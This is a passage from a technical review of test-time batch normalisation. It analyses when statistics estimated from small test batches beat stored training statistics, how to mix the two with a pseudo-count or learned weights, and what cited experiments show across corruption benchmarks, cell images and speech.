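Nado and colleagues re-estimated only the last layer's statistics, which is one way to keep estimation errors from building up across layers. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, this gave clearly worse results than using stored statistics in every layer. They concluded that the last layer cannot compensate for the misalignment of all the earlier ones. This fits the example with unequal scales, where the right mean and variance did not restore the right mixture of features, but it does not explain why re-estimating the last layer made the results worse. One possibility is that rescaling the last layer amplifies channels in which the earlier layers have left little useful signal.

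In a second, more encouraging experiment, Nado and colleagues removed all normalisation layers except one, just before the final linear layer. Re-estimating this layer's statistics kept most of the improvement in calibration that the full network gained from batch estimates. With a single normalisation layer, sampling errors cannot build up across layers. But the network had learned its features without any other normalisation, so the result does not contradict the first experiment.

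Both experiments varied the severity of the corruption rather than the batch size. With a small batch, a single layer near the output could be a poor choice for estimating the statistics. If that layer comes after the average over grid positions, each image supplies only one value per channel, so the sampling error is largest there.

### From activation errors to changed predictions

In *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, Kimura (2025) derives a bound on the loss for a single normalisation layer. If the mean is off by d, the layer's output changes by |γ|d/√(σ² + ε). The loss changes by at most L times this amount, where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network and the loss function can magnify a change. L includes all effects of depth, which Kimura takes as given. The bound only limits how much worse the adapted network can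 be than the unadapted one, so it cannot show that adaptation helps.

For the prediction itself, the last step is simpler. The final linear layer computes a score for each class, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. An error that raises all scores equally has no effect. What matters is the margin M, the difference between the two highest scores. If the errors in the features are independent and each has variance v, the error in the margin has variance

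v · ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

where w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors of the two classes. If this error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, it reverses the order of the two classes with these probabilities:

| Margin | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reversal | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The same noise therefore changes more predictions in a domain where the network already has small margins. Some of these changes correct old mistakes rather than introduce new ones. If 10% of predictions change, and 50% of those were right before but only 30% are right afterwards, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points.

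An error can change the network's confidence even if the prediction stays the same. With two classes and a margin M between their scores, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−M)), or 73% for a margin of 1. If a scale error doubles all scores, the confidence rises to 88% without any gain in accuracy. Random noise can also create false confidence. If two classes are equally likely and should have equal scores, an error of 0.7 in the margin, in either direction, produces 67% confidence in a prediction that is right only half the time. For an image with a large margin, the same kind of noise slightly lowers the average confidence, because the curve flattens near 100%.

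Calibration and accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions. Nado and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-v2, a newer test set collected to match the original. Batch estimates lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 8.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, the gap widened from 2.0 to 2.6 points for an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten networks and was already well calibrated.

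## Deciding whether batch estimates beat the stored statistics

Whether batch estimates beat the stored statistics in a new domain depends on the size of the shift and the number of independent observations in the batch.

### A break-even rule for one channel

The stored statistics turn a value that should be z into (σₜ/σₛ) · z + (μₜ − μₛ)/σₛ. Subtracting z gives the activation error. Since z averages 0 and z² averages 1, the mean squared error is

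D = (σₜ/σₛ − 1)² + ((μₜ − μₛ)/σₛ)²

This holds for any distribution, and more images do not reduce it. With batch estimates, the mean squared error in a Gaussian channel is about 1.5 divided by the effective sample size n_eff. Batch estimates therefore have the smaller error if

n_eff > 1.5/D

Suppose a channel's mean has moved by 0.25 stored standard deviations and its standard deviation has grown by a factor of 1.2. Then D = 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.1025, and 1.5/D is 14.6, so batch estimates have a lower error than the stored statistics from about 15 observations. The exact formula for images inside the batch also gives 15. For later images normalised with the same estimates, the break-even point rises to 20. In an exponential channel, the error is 3/n instead of 1.5/n, so the break-even point is about 29.

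| Shift of the mean, in σₛ | σₜ/σₛ | D | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Never enough |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.0125 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.1025 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 6 |

Because D contains squares, a shift half as large needs four times as many observations.

The number of images needed to supply fifteen independent observations depends on how many values each image provides and how correlated they are. In the late channel, with 49 positions and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each image is equivalent to about 3.2 independent observations of the mean, so five images are enough, or four after allowing for the smaller scatter of the variance estimate. But if each image supplies one value and all images come from a single run with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the batch is never equivalent to more than 3.3 independent images, so no batch from a single run would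 break even for this channel, however large it is.

### Judging the shift from the same batch

D depends on the target moments, which are unknown. Replacing them with the estimates m and s makes the shift look larger than it is, because sampling error moves m and s away from the stored values even if the domain has not changed. For small shifts in a Gaussian channel, this adds about 1.5/n_eff to D, so an unshifted channel appears, on average, to be at the break-even point.

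One can correct for this by requiring the measured D to exceed 3/n_eff. Suppose 16 independent observations have a mean 0.3σₛ away from the stored mean and a standard deviation of 1.3σₛ. The measured D is then 0.18, which is nearly twice 1.5/16 but just short of 3/16 (0.1875), so the evidence does not quite favour the batch estimates.

About 14% of unshifted Gaussian channels exceed even the stricter threshold by chance. Averaging the measured D over many channels reduces this noise, but it can hide a large shift in a few of them.

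### Why the rule does not settle accuracy

The channel from the first example has mean 2 and variance 4 in training, and mean 5 and variance 1 in the new domain, so D = 2.5 for the stored statistics. A layer that outputs 0 for every image erases the feature, yet its error is only 1. The stored statistics have a larger error but only shift and rescale the feature, which preserves the order of the images. Errors of the same size can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

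In a deep network, batch estimates do better than the rule suggests because they remove constant shifts inherited from earlier layers, whereas stored statistics pass those shifts on. But the sampling errors in batch estimates can add up from layer to layer.

The channels also differ in importance. If one channel in ten has shifted by one standard deviation and the others have not shifted, the average D is 0.1 and the break-even point is again 15 observations. Whether accuracy improves at that point depends on how much the classifier relies on the shifted channel and how sensitive it is to noise in the other nine.

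D multiplied by σₛ² is the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, one with the stored moments and one with the target moments. Schneider and colleagues averaged a normalised version of this distance over all layers and used it to predict accuracy on corrupted images. Within a single type of corruption, a linear fit to this average predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points. A line fitted to one corruption and applied to others in the same category, such as different kinds of blur, was off by 5 to 15 points. The size of the shift is therefore a good guide to the severity of a known type of corruption, but a poor one for comparing different types.

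### Accuracy by batch size

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary the batch size and use no stored statistics. In an early experiment with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues needed batches of about eight images to beat the unadapted network's mean corruption error of 76.7. The error flattened after 16 to 32 images and settled at 62.2. On CIFAR-10-C, Nado and colleagues saw only marginal improvements in calibration beyond 100 images.

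Su and colleagues later measured error rates for batch sizes down to a single image. The first three rows of the table use one corruption at a time, at the highest severity. The fourth row mixes all 15 corruptions at that severity. In the last row, the severity of each corruption rises from 1 to 5 and falls again.

| Error in % | Unadapted | n = 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
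| CIFAR-10-C | 43.50 | 20.35 | 20.82 | 23.06 | 31.62 | 38.57 | 89.83 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.45 | 35.50 | 36.29 | 39.67 | 52.73 | 73.24 | 98.91 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.00 | 66.40 | 68.60 | 70.79 | 83.10 | 92.74 | 99.22 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mixed | 43.50 | 33.77 | 34.05 | 35.51 | 40.72 | 45.05 | 89.83 |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing severity | 24.66 | 13.64 | 14.10 | 16.21 | 25.10 | 31.66 | 89.75 |

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, two images are enough for batch estimates to beat the stored statistics. On the mixed stream, batch estimates overtake the stored statistics between two and four images. In the other three rows, this happens between four and 16 images, with ImageNet-C and the stream of changing severity already close to break-even at four.

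On the two CIFAR benchmarks, the numbers follow a simple pattern:

error ≈ a + b/n

Here a is the error with an unlimited batch, and b/n is the error added by using a batch of n images. For CIFAR-10-C, the measured errors at n = 200 and n = 16 give a = 20.1 and b = 47. The formula predicts 20.8% at n = 64 and 31.9% at n = 4, close to the measured 20.82% and 31.62%. For CIFAR-100-C, a is 35.1 and b is 73, and the predictions are as good at n = 64 and slightly worse at n = 4. The added error thus shrinks as 1/n, like the mean squared activation error. The formula fails for one image, where normalisation removes the difference between images, and it fits ImageNet-C less well.

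Setting a + b/n equal to the unadapted error gives a break-even point for accuracy:

n = b/(unadapted error − a)

This formula has the same structure as the rule for one channel, with the effect of sampling error in the numerator and the effect of the shift in the denominator. For CIFAR-100-C, it gives 73/(46.45 − 35.1), or about 6.4 images. This benchmark needs more images than CIFAR-10-C partly because perfect statistics would reduce its error by only 11 percentage points instead of 23. A small batch also adds more error, probably because 100 classes leave smaller margins between the scores.

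Corruption severity may also explain why the two ImageNet-C results differ. Schneider and colleagues averaged over all five severities and needed about eight images, while Su and colleagues used only the highest severity and needed four or five.

### Mild shifts need larger batches

An average over a benchmark can hide conditions in which batch estimates lower accuracy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) therefore evaluates each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately, using 10,000 images per combination in batches of 200. Batch estimates raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on average but lowered it in seven of the 75 combinations.

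The seven cases where batch estimates lowered accuracy were all mild corruptions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at 1 and 2, and contrast and defocus blur at 1. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate on each of them. At brightness severity 1, the loss was 0.79 points. Under heavy impulse noise, which replaces random pixels, the unadapted network was 27.1% accurate, and batch estimates raised this to 63.7%. The average gain was 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for digital corruptions such as JPEG compression and 4.6 for weather.

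These results come from large batches, but they can also be used to estimate results for small ones. The network appears to be the one Su and colleagues used, since its accuracies match their unadapted error rates almost exactly. Their stream of changing severity consists mostly of milder corruptions, yet the fit gives b = 45 there, compared with 47 at the highest severity. A small batch therefore seems to reduce accuracy by about the same amount at any severity, while the benefit of new statistics varies greatly.

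| Severity | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, batches of 200 | Estimated break-even batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 12 |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 6 |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 4 |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 3 |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 2 |

The values in the last column are calculated with b = 45, not measured. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested three further batch sizes on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, but none below 32. Accuracy was 82.27% with 32 images, 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512, compared with 68.51% for the unadapted network. The formula a + b/n also fits these three values, with b = 46. Accuracy rose with batch size in all 12 conditions.

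Sampling error probably does not explain the whole loss in the seven harmed conditions. With b = 45, a batch of 200 loses only about 0.2 points to sampling error, so on slightly brightened images even statistics from an unlimited batch might do a little worse than the stored ones.

The choice then depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose estimates from batches of 200 lose 0.79 points relative to the stored statistics on most of a camera's images, but gain 23 points on occasional severely corrupted ones. Batch estimates do better overall if more than about 3.3% of the images are severely corrupted.

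### Shifts that new statistics hardly correct

In 2020, both groups that proposed batch estimates also tested them on images without artificial corruption, and the gains mostly disappeared. All networks in the table are ResNet-50s except the DenseNet-121 on ImageNet-A.

| Test set | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, batch estimates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.02% | 58.32% | Nado and colleagues |
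| ImageNet-A | 1.80% | 1.87% | Nado and colleagues |
| ObjectNet | 21.8% | 24.0% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 40.1% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, all corruptions shuffled | 38.9% | 39.1% | Schneider and colleagues |

On the original ImageNet test images, the stored statistics are essentially the target moments, so batch estimates can at best match them. Schneider and colleagues found that accuracy rose towards this limit as the batch grew. Results on ImageNet-V2 are similar, and the 3.7-point loss there comes from replacing good statistics with noisier ones. An ensemble of ten networks lost almost as much, falling from 65.50% to 62.08%.

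ObjectNet differs more from ImageNet, but its images differ in different ways. One object may lie on its side, and the next may stand in front of an unusual background. A single mean and variance for the batch can correct only what the images have in common. New statistics helped only with more than 64 images, and a ResNet-50 with group normalisation was still more accurate, at 29.2%. The shuffled version of ImageNet-C shows the same effect in a controlled test. New statistics lower the error substantially when each batch contains one corruption, but do almost nothing when corruptions and severities are mixed.

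Batch estimates can still beat the stored statistics when corruptions are mixed. They reduced the error on the mixed CIFAR-10-C stream by almost 10 points, and Nado and colleagues found that they gave better calibration than stored statistics even with up to 19 types of corruption at once.

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. These images share more of their style, and batch estimates helped once a batch had more than 32 images. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. New statistics correct hardly any of these errors, which suggests that the problem lies in the learned features.

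Batch estimates may not beat the stored statistics when a network was trained on a very large dataset. Schneider and colleagues found that new statistics improved the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7 on ImageNet-C. When the same architecture was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also saw a loss with a network trained on 300 million additional images. They suspect that such a large dataset already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics fit them fairly well.

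Training on deliberately distorted images also reduces the benefit of new statistics, but less strongly. For a ResNet-50 trained with two such techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix, new statistics lowered the mCE from 53.6 to 45.4, a gain of 8.2 points, compared with 14.5 for the standard network.

### Cell images and speech

A version of this problem occurs without artificial corruption in biology laboratories, where images of cells differ slightly between experiments because temperature, reagents and other conditions vary. Tong, Yao and colleagues (*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, 2026) worked with RxRx1, a collection of 125,510 microscope images from 51 experiments. The network has to recognise which of more than 1,100 genetic treatments the cells received, in experiments it was not trained on.

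A ResNet-50 reached 86.0% accuracy with statistics from the test images, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training and stored statistics. For the hardest of the four cell types, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 61.6%. On RxRx1-wilds, a version with three colour channels instead of six, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 40.4%.

These gains depend on how the laboratory forms its batches. All images in a batch came from the same culture plate, so they shared the conditions that the statistics are supposed to correct. The public leaderboard for RxRx1-wilds lists another implementation of test-time batch normalisation at 20.1%, compared with 29.9% for its ordinary baseline. Differences in batch composition could partly explain why this implementation did worse than the baseline when the earlier results showed gains, although the training methods differ too.

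Tong and colleagues also repeated the evaluation ten times at each batch size. With eight images, all methods that used test statistics lost much of their accuracy, and their results varied widely between runs. Larger batches raised accuracy and reduced this variation. Eight images are far too few here, even though the shift is real and each batch comes from one plate. A batch of eight contains almost none of the many treatments, and the visible differences between treatments are often small.

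Whether batch estimates help can depend on the choice of test data. Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, converted recordings of spoken words into images and classified them with a ResNet-50. They then added background noise, such as the sound of someone washing dishes. With this noise at the milder of two levels, batch estimates had opposite effects on two datasets.

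| Dataset | Error, stored statistics | Error, batch estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | 67.86% | 19.34% |
| SpeechCommands (30 words), standard split | 33.02% | 82.74% |
| SpeechCommands, random split | 26.68% | 22.97% |

The noise cannot explain the difference, because the second and third rows use the same noise and recordings from the same collection. Weak random noise produced the same pattern. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to mismatches between the training and test samples of each dataset. Another possible cause is the order of the recordings. If the standard test set lists them word by word, most batches contain a single word, and normalisation removes much of what identifies it. A random split would mix the words and avoid this. Running the standard test set again in shuffled order would show which explanation is right.

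### A test with one's own data

Published break-even batch sizes range from two images to more than 64, so operators have to measure the break-even point for their own system. This requires a large sample of target images, some of them labelled.

The first step is to compute reference moments from the whole sample. Batches of about 100 are probably large enough to keep sampling errors from building up between layers, as they were in Wu and Johnson's ImageNet test. The next step is to measure accuracy on the labelled images, once with the stored statistics and once with the reference moments. If the reference moments are no better, small batches are unlikely to help either, so the test can stop.

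The number of labels limits how small a gain one can detect. If switching to batch estimates changes whether the prediction is correct for 20% of 1,000 labelled images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points.

The next step is to draw many small batches of the intended size, compute new statistics from each, and apply each set of statistics to the same large set of labelled images that were not in the batches. Any spread in accuracy then comes from the statistics. Comparing accuracy on the small batches themselves would be misleading because it varies so much by chance. For a network that is right 80% of the time, accuracy on batches of eight has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points even with perfect statistics. The worst 5% of draws matter as much as the average, because a system that keeps its first estimates may have drawn one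 of them.

If the system normalises each batch with its own statistics, the batch must include the images being classified. One can then put each of a few hundred labelled probe images into many batches, alongside different images each time. If the network classifies a picture of a bus correctly in 15 of 20 batches and as a lorry in the other five, the picture counts as 0.75 correct in the average accuracy. The chance that two randomly chosen batches give different answers is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 37.5%. Average accuracy would not reveal this instability, which can matter a great deal if, for example, a doctor submits the same X-ray twice.

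All of this assumes random draws, so the last step is to repeat the test with the images in their real order. Cutting a recorded stream into consecutive batches preserves its runs of similar images and its changing class mix. Shuffling the same recording and testing again shows how much of the loss comes from the order. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C, this difference was 37 percentage points. Reporting mild and severe conditions separately also helps, since the average gain on CIFAR-10-C hid the seven conditions that got worse.

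### Two evaluation protocols

Results also depend on which statistics the evaluation allows. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki, 2026) compares two protocols. In the test-batch protocol, the network normalises each image with the statistics of its evaluation batch. In the batch-independent protocol, the network estimates the statistics beforehand and keeps them fixed, so no prediction depends on the other images in the evaluation batch.

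The experiments simulate a classifier that has learned several domains from labelled images and then receives unlabelled images from a new one, such as a new camera. After adapting to these images, it must classify images from all the domains. The table shows the average accuracy of ResNets on six benchmarks. While learning later domains, the networks also trained on 200 images kept from earlier ones.

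| Statistics used in the evaluation | Earlier domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics, no adaptation | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Fixed estimates from the new domain (batch-independent) | 42.3% | 55.7% |
| Evaluation batch, domains mixed (test-batch) | 62.6% | 51.2% |
| Evaluation batch, one domain per batch | 64.7% | 55.9% |

Statistics from the new domain raise accuracy there by 12.5 percentage points but lower it by almost 24 on the earlier domains, whose images they do not fit. The test-batch protocol avoids most of this loss because images from earlier domains contribute to the batch statistics. Sorting the evaluation images by domain gives the best balance, but a real system has no domain labels for its images, so it could not normally achieve the result in the last row.

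The second and third rows are medians over up to 18 adaptation methods and the last row uses only two, so small differences between these rows mean little. Most of the methods also change weights, but Li Combeau and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the shared statistics because it nearly disappears when each domain is normalised with its own.

The batches of new images in these experiments were large or numerous, so sampling error had little effect. With a small batch, the protocol matters even if there is only one domain. The test-batch protocol normalises each image with statistics from a batch that includes it. The batch-independent protocol applies the estimates to images outside the batch, and with a batch of eight Gaussian values, the mean squared activation error is about twice as large for those images as for images in the batch. A batch can therefore be large enough to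 beat the stored statistics under the test-batch protocol but too small for a system that estimates its statistics once and keeps them.

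## Mixing batch estimates with the stored statistics

A weighted average of the stored statistics and the batch estimates is less noisy than the batch estimates alone but more biased, and it can be more accurate than either.

### The pseudo-count

Schneider and colleagues normalise each batch with

mean = (N · μₛ + n · m)/(N + n)

variance = (N · σₛ² + n · s²)/(N + n)

The pseudo-count N is the number of examples the stored statistics count as. N = 0 gives pure batch estimates, and a very large N gives the stored statistics. A batch of n examples has weight w = n/(N + n), so eight images with N = 16 have a weight of one third.

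In the example with four images, the stored mean and variance are 2 and 4, the batch estimates are 5.4 and 0.695, and the true values are 5 and 1. With N = 1, the mixed mean is 4.72 and the mixed variance is 1.36. An image with x = 4 then has a normalised value of −0.62. The correct value is −1, and the batch estimates alone gave −1.68.

Mixing also prevents the worst failures of small batches, because the variance can't fall below Nσₛ²/(N + n). In the usually-zero channel, an image with the feature got a normalised value of 316 instead of 3 when the statistics came from a batch of eight images without it. If the domain has not changed, mixing with N = 1 reduces this to 9.9, and N = 16 reduces it to 3.8.

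### The best N for the mean

The stored mean adds a fixed bias of N(μₛ − μₜ)/(N + n) to the mixed mean, and the batch mean adds random error. For independent values, the mean squared error is

[N² · (μₜ − μₛ)² + n · σₜ²]/(N + n)²

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

N = σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)²

The stored mean should count for N = σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)² target values, whatever the batch size n. Its squared error is (μₜ − μₛ)², which is also the expected squared error of a mean computed from N target values. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, N is 1/0.25² = 16. With the best N, the expected squared error of the mixed mean is σₜ²/(N + n), as if the batch had N additional values.

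| Shift of the mean, in σₜ | Best N | Squared error, stored mean | Batch mean, n = 8 | Best mixture, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.111 |

The best N is also the batch size at which the stored mean and the batch mean are equally accurate. At that size, mixing them halves the squared error.

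A poor guess for N loses much of the benefit of mixing. With eight images and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, N = 4 gives an error of 0.063, no better than using the stored mean alone, and N = 64 gives 0.051. N is hard to choose in practice because the shift is unknown and a small batch gives a poor estimate of it.

In a convolutional layer, N is the number of independent observations. If each image provides 3.2 of them, as in the late channel with 49 positions, N = 16 corresponds to only five images.

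The variance has a different optimal N, roughly (κ − 1)σₜ⁴/(σₛ² − σₜ²)². If the stored variance is 50% too high, this formula gives 8 for a Gaussian channel and 32 for an exponential one. Using one N for both statistics and every channel is therefore a compromise.

### Proposition 1

Schneider and colleagues measure the gap between the mixed statistics and the target moments by the squared Wasserstein distance. For one channel, this is the squared error of the mean plus the squared error of the standard deviation. Its expected value over all batches has no simple formula, because the standard deviation is the square root of a random quantity. Their Proposition 1 encloses the expected value between a lower bound L and an upper bound U:

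L = (σₜ − √[(N · σₛ² + (n − 1) · σₜ²)/(N + n)])² + N² · (μₜ − μₛ)²/(N + n)² + n · σₜ²/(N + n)²

The square root in the first term is the standard deviation corresponding to the average mixed variance. The factor n − 1 appears because s² underestimates the variance on average. The second and third terms are the squared bias and sampling variance of the mean. L leaves out the random variation in the standard deviation, and U adds an allowance for it.

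The next table gives the bounds for eight images when the mean shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation and the variances equal 1. The upper bound uses a 95% level.

| N | L | Expected squared distance | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Very large | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The bounds are tight at N = 16, but U is far too high without the stored statistics.

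The proposition assumes independent, normally distributed values in a single channel. For many channels, Schneider and colleagues add up the bounds and ignore correlations. They also ignore the network's structure and assume that its error rate rises linearly with the distance, as their measurements suggest.

U is also not a strict upper bound on the expected value, because its derivation assumes that s² stays above a chi-square cut-off point, and in a few batches s² falls below it. For N > 0, setting the cut-off to zero would give a looser bound that always holds.

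L predicts almost the same best N at every batch size. In this example, the best N is 16.5 for batches of eight images and 16.1 for batches of 64.

### The measured grid

Schneider and colleagues also measured the mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C for many combinations of n and N. The unadapted network has an mCE of 76.7.

| Images n | N = 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
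| 1 | 117.76 | 72.80 | 71.39 | 72.72 | 74.28 | 75.36 | 16 |
| 2 | 98.11 | 72.36 | 69.63 | 70.39 | 72.39 | 74.16 | 16 |
| 4 | 81.10 | 70.27 | 67.48 | 67.69 | 69.77 | 72.19 | 16 |
| 8 | 71.56 | 67.56 | 65.60 | 65.02 | 66.70 | 69.41 | 32 |
| 16 | 66.82 | 65.32 | 64.29 | 63.32 | 63.81 | 66.19 | 32 |
| 32 | 64.51 | 63.87 | 63.38 | 62.72 | 62.21 | 63.22 | 64 |
| 64 | 63.33 | 63.05 | 62.81 | 62.43 | 61.95 | 61.68 | 128 |

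Even a single image improves the network at N = 16, but at N = 1 it makes the network worse than AlexNet. Eight images give 71.56 at N = 1 and 65.02 at N = 32, and the N = 32 result is better than that of 16 images at N = 1.

With eight images, N = 32 was also the best choice for six other networks, all trained for robustness in different ways. These results are slightly optimistic because N was chosen on the test corruptions. For their main results, Schneider and colleagues chose N on four other corruptions and still reached 65.0 with eight images. They recommend values of N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

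### Why the best N rises with n

In the grid, the best N rises from 16 to 128 as the batch size increases, whereas under the one-channel formula it would be constant. At the best N, the weight of the batch rises from 6% for one image to 33% for 16 images, then stays at 33% for larger batches. Under the formula, it would approach 100%.

Differences between channels do not explain this. If all channels share one N and their squared errors count equally, the best N depends on the average squared shift but still not on n, which cancels. Self-inclusion and near-zero variances do the most harm in the smallest batches, so they should raise the best N for those batches but not for large ones.

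A more likely reason is that the formula optimises the wrong quantity. It gives the statistics closest to the target moments, but the network may work best with different ones. With all 50,000 images and N = 0, sampling error is negligible and the mCE is 62.2. With 64 images and N = 128, the mCE is lower, at 61.68, so the stored statistics must do more than reduce noise.

Replacing the stored statistics with batch estimates lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 57.9% on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, and from 85.3% to 83.7% on PACS, which includes paintings, cartoons and sketches. You and colleagues see a mismatch between the new statistics and the old weights, which disturbs the features that separate the classes and could explain these drops. When they trained a new classifier on the features of labelled target images, it made fewer errors with batch estimates than with stored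 statistics on every task they show. The features seem to have kept their information about the classes, but in a form that the old classifier could not use as well.

A small change to the formula includes this effect. Suppose the network works best with a mean that lies a fraction p of the way from the stored mean to the target mean. Minimising the squared distance from that point gives

N = N₀/p + n · (1 − p)/p

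where N₀ is the old optimum, σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)². With p = 1/3 and N₀ = 4.7, this is about 14 + 2n, or 16, 18, 22, 30, 46, 78 and 142 for the seven rows of the grid. The measured optima are the nearest or second-nearest powers of two. Since both constants are chosen to fit, this shows only that the explanation can produce the observed pattern.

Results on CIFAR-10-C look similar. Lim and colleagues gave the batch estimates the same weight in every channel of a network and tested weights in steps of 0.1. The best weight was 0.1 for batches of one or two images, 0.2 for four, and 0.3 for 16, 64 and 200.

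The formula also treats the shift in each channel as fixed. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers depend on how earlier layers mixed their statistics, so changing N also changes those layers' shifts.

### Averaged variances and the variance of a mixture

The formula of Schneider and colleagues averages the two variances. The variance of a true mixture of source and target values, in the proportions 1 − w and w, has an additional term, as in a batch from several domains:

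(1 − w) · σₛ² + w · σₜ² + w(1 − w) · (μₛ − μₜ)²

Like Lim et al., Su et al. include this last term, with estimates in place of the target moments. You et al. instead average the standard deviations, which always gives a variance at or below the simple average of the variances.

For a channel with a stored mean of 2 and variance of 4, and a target mean of 5 and variance of 1, equal weights give a mixed mean of 3.5. The last two columns describe the target images after normalisation.

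| Method | Variance | Mean of the output | Standard deviation of the output | Mean squared activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standard deviations | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Average of variances | 2.50 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Variance of the mixture | 4.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The mixture variance is the worst of the three estimates of the target variance (1), because it includes the distance between the domains as well as the spread within them. It would be the correct variance for a layer that receives images from both domains in these proportions.

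But the mixture variance gives the smallest activation error here, because the mixed mean is still 1.5 too low and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the resulting shift. It also weakens the signal, reducing the output's standard deviation to 0.46.

The choice hardly matters when the shift is small. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and w = 1/3, the extra term is 1.4% of the variance. Sampling error in a small batch makes the term somewhat larger, which offsets part of the downward bias of s².

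### Fixed, learned and divergence-based weights

α-BN, the method of You and colleagues, uses a fixed weight. The stored statistics get 0.9 in classification and 0.7 in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, whatever the batch size. With a network trained on street scenes from a video game and tested on real ones, this raised the segmentation score from 28.4% to 43.9% without any training.

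Lim and colleagues' method, TTN, uses labelled source images to learn a separate batch weight for each channel before deployment. It alters each image, for example by changing its colours, and compares the gradients of γ and β for the original and altered versions. If the gradients point in different directions, the channel is sensitive to such changes, and its batch weight starts high. A rescaled gradient similarity of 0.2 gives a starting weight of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, while a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.01. TTN then adjusts the batch weights to classify altered training images correctly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. The network's own weights do not change.

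The learned batch weights fall from early to late layers. Lim and colleagues suggest that early layers carry most of a domain's style, while late layers carry mostly content. The smaller number of independent observations in late layers can hardly explain the fall, because TTN learned these weights with batches of 200. However, Schneider and colleagues found large shifts in both early and late layers of a ResNet-50, so the shift does not simply shrink with depth.

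Su and colleagues set a weight for the stored statistics in each layer while the model is in use. They treat the stored and target statistics as normal distributions and measure the divergence between them. They normalise the divergences across layers, clip them and rescale them to weights between 0 and 0.5. A layer with a larger divergence than the others relies more on the stored statistics. The method needs no labels or tuning, but the rule does not include n.

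### Results by batch size

Su and colleagues compared the fixed weight with the pseudo-count method at the highest severity.

| Error in % | Unadapted | n = 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fixed weight | 43.50 | 30.67 | 30.89 | 31.89 | 32.91 | 34.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, pseudo-count | 43.50 | 20.71 | 21.98 | 26.79 | 32.19 | 37.52 |
| ImageNet-C, fixed weight | 82.00 | 63.38 | 63.75 | 64.98 | 66.61 | 68.90 |
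| ImageNet-C, pseudo-count | 82.00 | 64.13 | 65.41 | 65.63 | 66.72 | 68.12 |

Both methods beat the unadapted network at every batch size, including a single image, where batch estimates alone fail almost completely. On CIFAR-10-C, a fixed weight of 0.9 on the stored statistics makes too little use of the information in large batches. On ImageNet-C, the same fixed weight does slightly better than the pseudo-count except at n = 1.

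Lim and colleagues used a CIFAR network trained to resist corruption, so its unadapted error is much lower.

| Error in % | n = 200 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, unadapted | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 |
| Fixed stored weight of 0.9 (α-BN) | 13.78 | 13.89 | 14.54 | 15.16 | 15.47 |
| Pseudo-count | 12.21 | 12.89 | 14.51 | 15.79 | 16.14 |
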